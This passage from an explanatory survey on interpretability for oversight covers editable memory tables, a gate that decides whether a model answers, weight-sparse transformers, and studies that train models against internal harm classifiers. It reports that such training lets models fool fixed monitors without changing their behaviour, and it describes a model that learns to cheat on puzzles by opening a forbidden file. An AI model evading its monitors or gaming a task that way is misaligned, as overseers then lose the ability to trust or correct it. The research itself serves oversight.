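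| Facts to combine | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Best other method, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

The lookup explains why written reasoning helps so much. The question contains the name "Fernando Santos" but not "United Kingdom", so a model that answers directly never looks up the second edit. If the model first writes that Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom, it supplies the key needed to find that edit. The model still failed on about three-quarters of the cases overall.

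### The argument that opacity only moves

Nobody had to read a stored vector to make these edits, since an optimiser found each δ. That is convenient, but it also supports a general objection to rebuilt components, which is that naming one part doesn't reduce the amount of unreadable computation and only moves it elsewhere. The argument has three premises:

1. Learned layers compute the part's input.
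2. Learned layers interpret its output.
3. The part's contents may be vectors that nobody can read.

The first premise is false for LongCat's table, because anyone can work out from the text which keys a sentence uses. It is partly true for the tables in DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, because their gates also read the residual stream. Changing a stored vector in those tables also changes how far the gate opens, so the changes no longer add up to δ. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated models but tested only the ungated version.

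The other two premises hold for all of these tables. The vector that produces "English" works only because of how the layers above respond to it, so further training of those layers could change its effect. The tables contain billions of unlabeled numbers.

An explicit component still helps an overseer if the behaviour has to pass through it. The overseer can then record, block or replace what passes through without understanding how the model computed it, as Cai and colleagues did when they switched off a handful of vectors. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept most of its trivia score with its tables set to zero, so an overseer who audited only the tables would miss most of what that model can recall about well-known subjects.

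The known-entity gate is a trained number, g, that determines whether a model answers or declines. The first premise applies fully to the gate, because its input is a vector that roughly half the network has computed. The second is weaker here, because the swap test measures whether later layers turn the gate's output into a refusal. The third hardly applies, because the gate is a single number trained on sampled answers.

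Most of the remaining opacity is therefore upstream of the gate. When the model declines to answer, an overseer has to ask why g was 0.2, and the gate can't show whether the cause was an obscure person or an odd phrasing of the question. But the overseer can log g for every question, send those with middling values to a human reviewer, and set g to 1 to see what the model would have said. These are gains only if nothing bypasses the gate, as the model's original refusals would if they were kept as a backup.

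The gate is also hard to edit. Its weights apply to every question, so changing them to make the model decline questions about one private person would affect questions about everyone else. A hand-written list of names is better for that purpose, even though it is a poor detector of what the model knows.

### Training on the warning signal

If a classifier detects harmful replies from a model's internal activity, developers may be tempted to use it for training as well as monitoring, by penalising the model for each reply the classifier flags. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of such a penalty into a change in which replies the model writes and a change in the internal activity, and therefore the score, for a reply whose text stays the same. Developers can remove the second effect by using the score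 only as a reward, so that no gradient passes through the classifier.

Fel and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that usually complied with harmful requests. When gradients passed through the classifier, its AUC on held-out replies fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they kept updating the classifier they trained against. When they used the classifier only as a reward, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In a longer run with gradients, the AUC fell to 0.30, which means the classifier usually ranked harmful replies as safer than safe ones.

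The models' replies changed as well as their internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the replies fell from about 0.70 to between 0.16 and 0.19 when the models were trained with gradients through the classifier, and to 0.01 with a reward computed on a frozen copy of the model. But the models trained with that reward refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for those trained through the classifier. Each setting had only one run.

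A reinforcement-learning experiment with three runs per method gave a similar result. A 9-billion-parameter model had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Ordinary training raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalties based on an internal detector nearly eliminated file opening and raised the rate of honest solutions to at least 96%. The original detector's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through it, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not.

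In both experiments, a new linear classifier trained on the altered model recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. This reconciles the results with *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which reports that harmful or dishonest replies remain detectable after training through continuously updated classifiers. That finding depends on freshly trained classifiers, and an overseer who kept using the old one would be misled. The paper also found that models could easily pass a classifier left fixed during training without changing their behaviour. Continuous updates did change behaviour, sometimes oddly. One model answered a question about how to make a bomb by describing a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas.

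The training method may matter too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that toxicity stayed detectable after training on preferences between replies, but after ordinary supervised fine-tuning the researchers had to retrain the classifier to detect it.

Retraining a classifier requires new labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxic text because people can recognise it. They are much harder to get for deception, because deceptive text may look fine. The recovery results are therefore less reassuring for deception, where an internal warning would be most valuable.

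Even a new linear classifier can miss information the model still uses. Fel and colleagues used an erasure method to remove the linear trace of whether a photograph's background was land or water from one layer of an image model. A new linear classifier at that layer then reached an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98, and the linear trace returned within two layers. They propose checking a monitor at five levels: the original classifier, a new linear one, a nonlinear one, a classifier at another layer, and a separate model that reads the inputs or outputs.

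A model can encode information without relying on it. In one experiment, researchers trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds using photographs whose background always matched the bird. They penalised any change in the model's answer when the background signal changed. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to at least 93%, and with some versions of the penalty the original classifier could still read the background almost perfectly. An overseer can therefore still see information that the model has stopped using.

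The known-entity gate is exposed to the worse of the two effects. It is computed at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so its value g is the same for every possible reply. A reward based on g alone therefore can't favor one reply over another. If developers let gradients pass through g instead, training can lower the penalty only by changing the internal activity that g measures. Developers should therefore keep g out of the loss, except in the gate's own label term. The gate's labels are easy to renew, however, which gives it one advantage over a deception detector.

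### Making the whole network sparser

Another approach is to make the whole network easier to read, including the layers before and after a rebuilt component. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

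They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

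Reading another circuit, which closes nested lists, made it possible to predict failures on new inputs, and such predictions are the evidence needed to show that a reading is correct. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list as if it were flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused an error, as they expected. Making the list longer caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability as well.

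Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to use, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match the best models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Some parts still have several functions, and each of the three circuits the researchers examined closely took about a day of one person's work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

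For ordinary models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the existing one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity at every layer. Training rewards the pair for giving the same output when part of the computation runs in one model and the rest in the other. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

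These tests show that a bridge can carry a change from the sparse model into the ordinary one, but they don't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way. The bridges are also learned, so some of the opacity may have moved into them. The paper suggests building a bridged sparse model for just one narrow behaviour, such as refusal, which would take less compute. For a known-entity gate, such a model could help explain the upstream computation that produces g.

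### Judging a part by what people can do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask whether a finding leads someone to act differently, how precisely the researchers specify that action, and whether they have tested it. A method should also beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in other settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. Beating the alternatives is often the hardest requirement to meet. On AxBench, a benchmark the paper cites, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

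EngramEdit does fairly well by this standard. The action is precise, and the researchers compared it with several kinds of fine-tuning and tested its side effects. But they did not compare it with putting the new fact in the prompt, which needs no access to the model's weights and doesn't depend on matching a key. For a few facts, prompting may well be better. Editing the table makes more sense for thousands of facts, which would take up a lot of space in every prompt.

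One objection is that nobody can predict which curiosity-driven findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this. They ask only that researchers track usefulness, not that every study demonstrate it. Others argue that safety is the only use that should count, and that better performance is a risky by-product. Orgad and colleagues count both safety and performance, and cite the influence of induction heads on the design of the Mamba architecture as a success.

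Their definition of "actionable" is too broad for oversight. Shifted keys meet it because they improved language models, even though they gave overseers no new way to read or control a model. A developer who says that a component helps oversight should say who will use it and how. For a known-entity gate, the user could be a reviewer deciding which answers to check. The gate would then have to help the reviewer catch more false biographies in the same time than either a classifier outside the model or a check of whether several sampled answers agree.
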